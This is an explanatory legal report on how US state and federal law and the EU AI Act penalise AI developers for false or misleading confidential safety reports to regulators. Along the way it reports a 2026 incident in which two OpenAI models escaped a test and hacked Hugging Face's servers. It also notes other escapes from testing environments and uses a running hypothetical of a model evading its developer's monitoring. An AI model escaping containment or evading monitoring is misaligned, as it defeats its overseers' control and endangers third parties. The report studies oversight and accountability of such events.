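# Liability for false or misleading confidential statements to AI regulators

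## What do AI developers tell regulators in confidence, and why might it be false?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish some safety documents on their websites and to send others to a state agency in confidence. Researchers can rerun a published experiment and rivals can dispute an exaggerated claim, but neither can check a confidential submission, which is a report that a developer gives to a government body and that the public has no right to obtain. The main legal safeguard against a false submission is liability, the penalty that a developer risks by making it.

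The three laws use mostly the same terms. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if its corporate group also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind. The list covers a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; and a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

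### What goes to the state in confidence

California legislated first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The act's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides for two kinds of confidential report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Large frontier developers must send the office internal-use summaries, which cover any assessment they have made of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research long before it sells access to anyone. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The legislature did not prescribe what a summary must contain or ask for the test results behind it, so the office receives the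 company's condensed version of its own findings. The developer also chooses the tests, since each company describes in its own safety framework how it assesses internal use.

Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents. Four events qualify:

- unauthorised access to, or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model what it is), if death or injury results
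- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must file a report within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

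These thresholds are high. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test and got into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a startup that hosts models and datasets for other developers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The deception category also excludes anything a model does in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, so the company does not have to report that behavior under this category. Until the company releases the model, the internal-use summary is the only routine document from which the state would learn the evaluation's result.

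New York and Illinois adapted California's design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor until 2028. It sets no later date for internal-use summaries, so these appear to be due from 2027.

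| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; for incidents, also the Attorney General |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the agency agrees to |
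| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts enough for a reasonable belief, that one occurred | Within 72 hours of having facts enough for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Exemption from | California Public Records Act | Article 6 of the Public Officers Law | Freedom of Information Act |
| Yearly report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | First due by 1 January 2029 |

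European rules also set deadlines. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to the European AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm (Kodama and Chen 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

All three legislatures exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, which let anyone demand a copy of a document that a state agency holds. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page for the state's reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites developers to "confidentially submit" both, and only staff with a specific need to know may read anything about internal use. California's legislature wrote in the act that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident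 if disclosed. The concern is fair, because a frank account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help someone make another model do the same.

Bargaining also played a part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from shortly before the bill passed, lists changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and had summaries sent to the state in confidence instead. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which made false assessments harder to catch, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

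New York's exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the state's general business law, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, because section 1422 itself provides for developers to submit the summaries confidentially.

Officials can share some of this material within government. New York's office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other public bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois cover incident reports but do not mention the summaries.

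### What the public gets

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out their rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

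A company must publish the transparency report when it deploys a model, which the laws define as making the model available to a third party. A company that keeps a model in-house therefore doesn't have to publish one, even if the model does much of its research. Outsiders may not read about the assessments until the company releases the model months later, and they may never read about them if it doesn't release the model.

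The state agencies will send the governor and legislature yearly reports of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's first report will come after 1 January 2027. It will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California does not require a similar report on internal-use summaries. New York and Illinois tell their agencies to include other information that the agencies consider relevant to frontier model safety, which could include general remarks on the summaries. Because the reports do not identify the companies involved, readers cannot use them to check a particular company's account of an incident.

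*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, uses its title to describe the law's approach. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report also calls on California to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents. When a submission is confidential, officials must do most of the verifying, and they start from what the company chose to send.

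### Why a developer might shade a report

The motives that follow are inferences from a developer's incentives. They are not findings about how any company has behaved.

Release dates put the most immediate pressure on developers to understate risk. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for an agency to approve a model's safety, but each requires the developer to follow its own framework, which may call for extra safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. A worrying result can therefore delay the release by weeks for further testing, which a finding of no material risk would avoid. Reporting an unresolved problem to a state agency also creates a record that the company will have to explain if it releases the model and something goes wrong.

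Candour may also bring new restrictions. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release issued by the Governor of California on 18 November, sets out proposals to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Its reasons include dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. A developer could conclude that every frank report strengthens the case for restricting it. Internal-use summaries are especially sensitive because a company that automates its own research does so with models it runs in-house.

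Developers may also mislead regulators to avoid embarrassment and the lawsuits that can follow. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, accusing it of making AI agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). OpenAI had itself disclosed the incident. Other companies might conclude that disclosure invites lawsuits, although this incident involved another firm's servers and could have become public anyway. A bad result on an internal test has no outside victim, so keeping quiet about it is less risky. Confidentiality weakens this motive, since a developer has less to fear from an admission that only officials will read.

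Some incentives favour disclosure. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A company that expects the facts to emerge also has good reason to disclose them first.

False statements that come from hope are the hardest to police. An AI model may behave differently on two runs of the same test, and a badly built test can produce an alarming result that means nothing. Staff who want a release to go ahead can set such a result aside, run the test again, and report the run that came out well. They may sincerely believe, sometimes rightly, that they are correcting an error.

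### The missing test, and the legal terms for it

Suppose a large frontier developer in California has used a new model in-house for three months and plans to release it in six weeks. Its safety team has run tests to see whether the model would try to evade the company's monitoring. Nearly all the results were reassuring, but in one test the model did evade the monitoring. The team suspected the test was flawed and had not settled the question when the quarterly summary was due. The company wrote to the Office of Emergency Services that it had found no material risk from internal use, and it did not mention the test.

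A *falsehood* is a statement that does not match the facts. If the company had written that every test came back clean, that would have been a falsehood. Its claim of "no material risk" is harder to classify, because it is a judgement about the evidence as a whole.

A *misleading statement* leaves a false impression even if it is literally true. An official who reads that the company found no material risk may well assume that no test suggested one. An *omission* is a failure to mention something, such as a test that did suggest a risk. As a rule, the law punishes an omission only if the speaker had a duty to disclose the missing fact, or if leaving it out turned what the speaker did say into a half-truth, as leaving out that test may have done.

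A statement is *material* if it is capable of influencing the decision of the body that receives it. The company instead used the word to describe how serious the risk was. The statement could be material even if the risk proved trivial, because officials who knew of the test would have asked questions before the release.

*Mental state* refers to what the speaker must have known or intended, or how careless they must have been, to be liable. The employee who wrote the summary may have known about the test and hidden it, may have sincerely believed it was broken, or may never have been told about it. The office receives the same sentence in each case, but the employee's mental state can determine whether anyone is liable for it. The state laws excuse a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

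*Civil liability* here means that the government can sue for money, and it generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. *Criminal liability* requires a prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a person who is convicted can go to prison. The penalties in the three state AI laws are civil. The best-known criminal prohibition on false statements is a much older federal statute that covers only matters within the federal government's jurisdiction.

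## When is lying to a federal agency a crime?

The general federal ban on false statements is section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code, the volume of federal law that deals with crimes. It descends from a statute of 1863 and now covers all three branches of the federal government. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, a guide for federal prosecutors, the government must prove five things beyond reasonable doubt when it charges someone with making a false statement:

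- the defendant made a statement, or made or used a document
- the statement or document was false or fraudulent
- it was material
- the defendant acted knowingly and willfully
- the statement concerned an activity within the jurisdiction of the federal agency to which it was addressed.

Section 1001 does not require an oath, so it applies equally to an unsworn email or a remark in a phone call. Perjury, a separate crime, does require one, as the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains. Under section 1001, a single witness can prove that the statement was false.

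A false statement can be a crime even if the speaker had no obligation to make it. In *United States v. Arcadipane* (1994), a federal appeals court described section 1001 as a "blanket proscription" against false statements to federal agencies, "whether or not legally required". A company that doubts an agency's right to ask a question can refuse to answer, or can answer honestly and challenge the request by other means, but the Supreme Court held in *Bryson v. United States* (1969) that it cannot lie. Even a one-word false denial to an investigator can be a crime, although Justice Department policy is not to charge a suspect who merely denies guilt during an investigation.

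### False statements, false documents and concealment

Under the section, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *Statements or entries generally*, a person commits the offence by making a materially false statement, by making or using a document that they know contains one, or by concealing a material fact through "any trick, scheme, or device". A false written report to an agency could come under either of the first two.

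Concealment is harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. The Department of Justice says that duty comes from federal statutes, regulations and government forms. A general obligation to be candid is not enough. The Congressional Research Service cites a case in which a court held that a federal employee's ethical duty to report waste and fraud could not support a conviction. In another case it cites, the court required fair notice of the duty to make the particular disclosure.

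Suppose the developer whose model evaded its monitoring in one test had sent its summary to a federal agency voluntarily. If the summary said that every test had come back clean, the developer made a false statement, and it would be no defence that the summary was voluntary. If the summary described the model and didn't mention testing, the developer probably committed no offence, since no federal rule required it to mention the test. The developer actually wrote that it had found "no material risk", and whether that was an offence would depend on how courts treat opinions and half-truths.

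Developers had a federal duty of this kind for a time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing certain powerful models, including the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, traced the requirement to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Commerce had begun to enforce the requirement by 29 January 2024. A company that hid a test result the department required it to report could have faced a concealment charge. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

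Prosecutors must also identify the false words precisely. In *United States v. Lambert* (1974), the indictment accused a man of telling the FBI that police had "severely beaten" him. He had said that they "physically mistreated" him, and the appeals court ruled that the case failed because of the mismatch. The Department of Justice uses *Lambert* to warn prosecutors against paraphrasing. A prosecutor who thought a forty-page risk report was too reassuring would therefore have to choose particular sentences and prove them false.

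### When a falsehood is material

A false statement is a crime only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the agency's decision. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court divided materiality into three questions. The first two, what the defendant said and what decision the agency was trying to make, are questions of fact. The third is whether the statement was material to that decision, which requires applying the legal standard to those facts. The Court held that the jury must decide materiality because the Constitution entitles a defendant to a jury's verdict on every element of a crime.

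The test for materiality is objective. Applying *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court considered whether a statement was of a type that could influence a reasonable decision maker. It does not matter whether the actual official believed the statement, or even read it. One defendant argued that the sums on his false tax forms were so ludicrous that no tax agent would have believed them. The court replied that large sums "cry out for attention" and upheld the finding that the forms were material. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a false report by showing that no official had opened it.

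Correcting a lie does not undo the crime, although the timing can matter. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a court threw out a conviction because the defendant had tried to correct the statement shortly after presenting it, which undermined the proof that the statement was material. A developer that finds a mistake in a report it filed honestly did not knowingly make a false statement, and section 1001 does not itself require anyone to update a statement.

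### What the speaker must have known

The word "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness. The prosecution must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. An executive who suspected the monitoring tests had gone badly and told staff to hold the results until the report was signed could be convicted on the second ground. An executive who trusted a reassuring memo and never thought to check it probably could not be.

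Federal appeals courts disagree about what "willfully" means. The First Circuit, which covers much of New England, requires only that the defendant made the statement deliberately and knew it was false. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, also requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The Department of Justice has adopted the stricter reading and tells its prosecutors to follow it even where the local court would accept less. They must prove that the defendant knew in a general sense that the law forbade the conduct, but not that the defendant had heard of section 1001.

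This extra burden is probably light when a company's legal department has reviewed the report, since the people who approved it would struggle to claim they thought lying to the government was lawful. It could matter more for an engineer who carelessly answers an informal question from government testers with something the engineer knows is wrong.

Courts also disagree on whether the prosecution must prove an intent to deceive. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits require it. Most other circuits do not, and the Justice Department agrees with them. The Congressional Research Service lists intent to deceive as part of the offence, but it relies on an Eleventh Circuit case, so its description overstates what prosecutors must prove in much of the country.

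Companies can commit the offence too. Federal law defines "whoever" to include corporations, and a corporation is generally criminally liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their authority and at least partly for its benefit.

### What counts as a federal matter

The false statement must concern a matter within federal jurisdiction, a phrase the Supreme Court has read broadly. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Court held that an agency has jurisdiction when it has the power to exercise authority in a particular situation. Authority to investigate or a statutory basis for requesting the information is enough, even if the agency cannot issue a binding decision. The phrase excludes matters peripheral to the agency's business.

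In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the speaker need not know that a federal agency is involved, because "knowingly and willfully" applies to the lie and not to the jurisdictional element. The statement also need not go directly to an agency. The Department of Justice cites a 1984 case in which the defendant gave falsified test reports to a private firm building a nuclear power plant. This was enough because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated the plant. An outside laboratory that invented safety results for an AI developer could be in a similar position if the developer needed them for a federal review.

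### Voluntary dealings with Washington

Frontier developers already give the federal government much material that no law requires them to provide. One recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models for national security risks, often before their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI had already announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had never been released to the public.

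Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. A company could lie by saying that it had removed all the safeguards when some remained, or that it had supplied the model it planned to release when it actually planned to release a more capable one. It could also misreport its own test results.

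Section 1001 would probably cover such a lie, although this is an inference from older cases about other agencies. The Secretary of Commerce has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, so evaluating models is one of its official functions. CAISI cannot block a release, but under *Rodgers*, section 1001 does not require an agency to have the power to issue binding orders.

The defence would have a better argument on materiality, because the prosecution has to name a decision that the lie could have influenced, and CAISI does not approve or reject models. But the prosecution could plausibly argue that a false claim about safeguards could lead the testers to choose the wrong tests, or to tell other agencies that a model was weaker than it was. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has also stated the test more loosely, as whether the falsehood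 could affect "the exercise of governmental functions".

The link to a decision is clearer under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

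Suppose a developer's own tests showed that its new model could break into a well-defended network without help. If the company told the agency that the model had failed those tests, the lie could influence the decision on whether to designate the model. Although the review was voluntary, the company could not lawfully lie in it once it took part. The order's confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements would not protect a false statement from prosecution.

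A developer that left out a bad test result, rather than misreporting it, would have a strong defense against a concealment charge, because the order does not itself require developers to hand over test results. The framework might change that if it includes a government form asking for all relevant results, which could create a duty to disclose them. Outsiders cannot tell whether there is such a form, because the government has kept the framework secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework met its August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

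Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The headline of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reflects the commitment's limited legal force. A company would not violate section 1001 merely by failing to carry out a promised audit, but it probably would if it told a federal agency that an auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place.

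### Prison terms, fines and the time limit

The maximum prison term is five years. It rises to eight if the offence involves terrorism or relates to certain sex crimes, neither of which is likely to apply to a safety report.

Under another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, a court can fine an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000. If the offence produced a financial gain, or caused someone else a financial loss, the court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss, if that is higher. This alternative could matter a great deal to an AI company. If a false report allowed it to release a model three months early, prosecutors might argue that the gain included three months of profit. They would have to show that the lie produced the profit, which would be difficult if the release needed no agency's approval.

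Actual sentences may fall well below the maximum. Federal sentencing guidelines give an ordinary section 1001 offence a starting level of six, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the level rises mainly with the financial loss. The increases begin above $6,500 and reach thirty levels when the loss exceeds $550 million. A lie that concealed a dangerous capability might cause no measurable loss if officials caught it before anyone was harmed.

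Prosecutors have five years to bring a charge, counted from when the defendant makes the statement or submits the document, not from when someone discovers the lie. If a developer filed a false report in March 2027 and an accident exposed it in June 2032, a section 1001 prosecution over that report would come too late. This deadline is a bigger problem for confidential submissions because so few people are in a position to notice a falsehood in time.

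### Reports that go only to a state

Section 1001 covers matters within the jurisdiction of "the Government of the United States", but the duties to send confidential submissions to agencies in California, New York and Illinois come from state law. A false internal-use summary therefore normally falls outside the federal statute, even if the lie is deliberate.

Lying to a state agency can also be a federal crime if the agency does federal work. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Wright* (1993), the defendant managed a water treatment plant in Oklahoma. Each month he sent the county health department figures on the cloudiness of the water, although nobody had taken or analysed the samples. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given Oklahoma primary responsibility for enforcing drinking-water standards, and Wright sent nothing to the EPA. Both sides accepted that he had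 not known the EPA was involved. A grand jury indicted him on seven counts. He pleaded guilty to three, while keeping the right to appeal on jurisdiction, and lost the appeal.

The court reasoned that EPA regulations required the cloudiness data and that the EPA could still enforce its rules in Oklahoma. It also noted that the agency audited the state's programme, inspected a random selection of operating reports, and paid the state about $500,000 to $700,000 a year, based partly on those evaluations. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result for falsified reports to a state water district, according to ELR's *United States v. White* (2001).

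Almost none of this is true of the state AI laws. No federal regulation requires a developer to write an internal-use summary, and no federal agency has delegated the work to California or audits how the state does it. That would change if Congress set national AI standards and allowed states to enforce them, as it did for drinking water.

The remaining possible basis for federal jurisdiction is federal money. In *Wright*, the Tenth Circuit added that a state agency's use of federal funds is generally enough by itself to establish jurisdiction. California's Office of Emergency Services administers federal disaster grants, so a prosecutor could try to rely on that statement. The argument would be unlikely to succeed in California. In *United States v. Facchini* (1989), the Ninth Circuit considered false claims for unemployment benefits, some of them made to Oregon's state programme. It required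 a "direct relationship" between the false statement and an authorised function of a federal agency, and found none because the Department of Labor had no power to control the award of state benefits. The Ninth Circuit was still using *Facchini* to explain the statute in 2007.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, disagrees. It upheld the conviction of a man who lied on an application to Georgia's unemployment fund. The Department of Justice's brief described the fund as a programme that federal officials approved and supervised. FindLaw's copy of *Herring v. United States* shows that the government acknowledged the conflict between the two courts, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1991.

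The outcome is less certain in New York and Illinois, which are in other circuits. In the Illinois circuit, for example, a court upheld jurisdiction over false payroll reports to a state transport agency, but federal money was paying for the highway project that the payrolls described. A disaster grant to an emergency agency has no comparable connection with a report on an AI model.

A false report to a state agency may also be a federal crime if the state sends it on to the federal government. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* discusses *United States v. Candella* (1973), in which a city was moving businesses under a federal contract and the movers' records were false. The records did not have to reach a federal agency. It was enough that someone contemplated their use in a federal matter, and one of their purposes was to leave a trail for federal auditors.

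A developer's summary is different, because its intended reader is a state official. New York's office may share summaries with other public bodies, so a prosecutor could argue that every developer contemplates federal use. That argument goes well beyond *Candella*, because the possibility of sharing is not the same as a federal matter in which officials plan to use the report. In a 2023 ruling on where a trial could take place, the Ninth Circuit held that the offence is complete when the speaker makes the statement and does not depend on later events. If so, a state official could not turn a lie into a federal crime by forwarding it later.

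The route to federal liability is much more direct if a developer sends CAISI a copy of its state report or repeats the claim when the FBI calls, because it is then making the statement to a federal body. A lie told only to state officials may also be a federal crime if they are working with federal investigators. The Congressional Research Service cites a conviction for false statements to a state deputy fire marshal during a joint investigation. The same could happen if California and the FBI together investigated a cyberattack by an AI model.

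### Falsified records and obstruction

Two related crimes involve interfering with the government's work. *Obstruction of Justice* (Doyle, 2007) defines obstruction broadly as frustrating the government's purposes through violence, corruption, destruction of evidence or deceit.

18 U.S.C. § 1519 makes it a crime to destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with intent to impede or influence a federal investigation, or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum prison term is 20 years, compared with five for an ordinary false statement. The investigation need not have started if the person acted in contemplation of it. Section 1519 also covers documents that never leave the company. An employee who deleted the log of the failed monitoring test because federal officials were likely to ask for it could be guilty without having told the government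 anything.

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1505, it is a crime to corruptly obstruct a pending proceeding before a federal agency, or an inquiry by Congress. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Federal law defines "corruptly" to include making a misleading statement or withholding information for an improper purpose, so the section can apply to a statement that is literally true. A formal investigation by a federal agency would normally count as a pending proceeding, but CAISI's routine voluntary testing may not. Neither section covers state reports, because both require a connection to federal business.

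It is unclear whether prosecutors have ever charged a frontier AI developer under any of these statutes over a safety report. The leading cases come from fields such as water treatment, taxation and public benefits. Grand juries work in secret, so an investigation could be under way without the public knowing. Cruise, which ran self-driving taxis, faced a federal charge over a false crash report, but it did not develop frontier models.

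## What do frontier AI laws say about false statements?

Section 1001 does not cover most of the reports that developers send to state agencies, but the state AI laws have their own bans on false statements. California, New York and Illinois use the same wording. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its frontier AI framework. Neither rule applies to a good-faith statement that was reasonable under the circumstances.

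The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission fine companies that supply it with incorrect information. Congress has passed no comparable law. One proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The table uses the July version.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Article 101) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
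|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All frontier developers; large ones have an extra duty about their frameworks | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose AI models | All frontier developers for transparency reports; very large ones for post-assessment reports |
| Statements covered | Any statement on the listed subjects, public or confidential | As in California | As in California | Answers to the Commission's requests; possibly volunteered information | Transparency reports, and post-assessment reports to the Commerce Department |
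| Mental state | None specified | None specified | None specified | Intent or negligence | Knowledge for transparency reports; none specified for post-assessment reports |
| Exception | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable | None | Good faith and reasonable, for transparency reports only |
| Who can be fined | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Every provider covered | Every developer covered |
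| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |
| Who enforces | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission | US Attorney General, and state Attorneys General who opt in |

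The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed text, which is the bill as it stood before final passage.

### Confidential reports under the state bans

As written, the state bans apply regardless of where a developer makes a statement or who receives it. Based on the wording in AGORA's copy of California's act, the ban covers statements in a blog post, testimony to a committee or a confidential email to the Office of Emergency Services, as long as they concern one of the listed subjects.

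The layout of the California and Illinois acts supports this reading, because both put the ban immediately after the clause that requires internal-use summaries, in the same section. New York's act puts the ban in a section called "transparency requirements" and the summaries in the next one, called "reporting", so a company there could argue that the ban covers only published documents. That argument looks weak, because the legislature limited the redaction clause in the same section as the ban to cases where a developer "publishes documents" but put no such limit in the ban.

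The subject of the statement is a more important limit. An internal-use summary is about catastrophic risk by definition, so the ban covers almost any serious falsehood in it. An incident report may not be about catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to a single injury, which is far less harm than a catastrophic risk involves. Suppose a developer discovered such a theft in February but told the state it was discovered in March, to hide a missed deadline. The false date might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

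If the developer was large, the Attorney General could argue that it misrepresented its compliance with its own framework, which must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A smaller developer is not required to have a framework, and the second part of the ban does not apply to it.

New York's act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, according to the New York State Senate text. A false summary about a model that the company runs only in California might fall outside New York's ban, but the ban would probably apply if a few employees used the model from a Manhattan office.

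In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework starts in 2028, but the General Assembly did not delay the ban on false statements. A developer that has already published a framework for California could therefore break the Illinois ban in 2027 by lying about whether it follows that framework.

### What the speaker must have known

Unlike section 1001, the state bans do not mention knowledge or intent. The only protection for an honest mistake is the good-faith exception, which requires the developer to meet two conditions.

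An employee writing the quarterly summary might copy last quarter's conclusion without asking whether anyone has run new tests, when in fact someone has and the results were bad. The company may satisfy the good-faith condition because the employee sincerely believed the summary, but it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. In practice the state standard is close to negligence, and an Attorney General could win a case that a federal prosecutor would have to drop.

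None of the acts specifies who has to prove good faith. Courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception. If they did so here, the company would have to produce its test records and explain what its staff knew. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have to obtain that evidence from the company to prove a lack of good faith.

The acts also do not define "materially". Courts would probably apply the familiar test of whether the statement could influence the decision of the body receiving it. That test suits a report to an agency better than an interview, since a newspaper reader has no official decision to make.

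### Developers that break the ban but cannot be fined

All three bans apply to all frontier developers, but the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. For example, a company that trains a model above the computing threshold and earns $300 million a year must not mislead the state about catastrophic risk, but the AI law sets no fine for doing so.

The definition of a large developer widens this gap because it is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup that earned $50 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not become a large developer until 2029, so it could send the state a false incident report in 2028 without risking the act's penalty. Revenue from affiliates counts, so a small laboratory controlled by a large technology company could not avoid the penalty this way.

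An Attorney General might be able to sue a small developer over a false statement under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over any unlawful business practice, including the breach of another statute, and to seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly act illegally. Both AI acts preserve other remedies under existing law. A small developer would reply that the legislature chose to fine only large companies and that the state should not use other laws to avoid that limit. It is hard to predict which side would win.

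Because smaller developers owe the state only incident reports, the gap matters most after something has already gone wrong.

### Other ways to punish a false report

A large developer can incur the same penalty by failing to transmit a "compliant document". The Attorney General could argue that a summary that misdescribes an assessment does not comply with the duty to summarise it. This argument would help the state because the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A company would answer that the legislature dealt with false statements in a specific clause, and that the state cannot avoid the exception by relabelling the same conduct. The company probably has the better argument if the state's only complaint is that a sentence is wrong.

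The state has a stronger case when a company leaves out an entire assessment. The law requires the company to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a company carried out three assessments and summarised only the two reassuring ones, it failed to send a required summary, whether or not what it did send was misleading. It is less clear whether a single test counts as an assessment. The developer in the earlier example, whose model evaded monitoring in one test, would say that the test was part of a larger assessment that it did summarise.

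Failing to comply with a published framework is also a violation. Suppose a company promises in its framework to report every evasion of monitoring to its safety committee before completing a summary. If staff skipped that step, the Attorney General could seek a penalty without proving that the summary was false. Developers therefore have a reason to make fewer specific promises in their frameworks.

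The acts set the maximum penalty "per violation" without explaining how to count violations. Suppose a company repeats the same falsehood in four quarterly summaries, and a court treats each summary as one violation. The company would pay at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York or Illinois, where the maximum is $1 million for the first summary and $3 million for each of the other three. If a court counted each false sentence separately, the totals would be higher. The actual penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but the acts don't define severity either.

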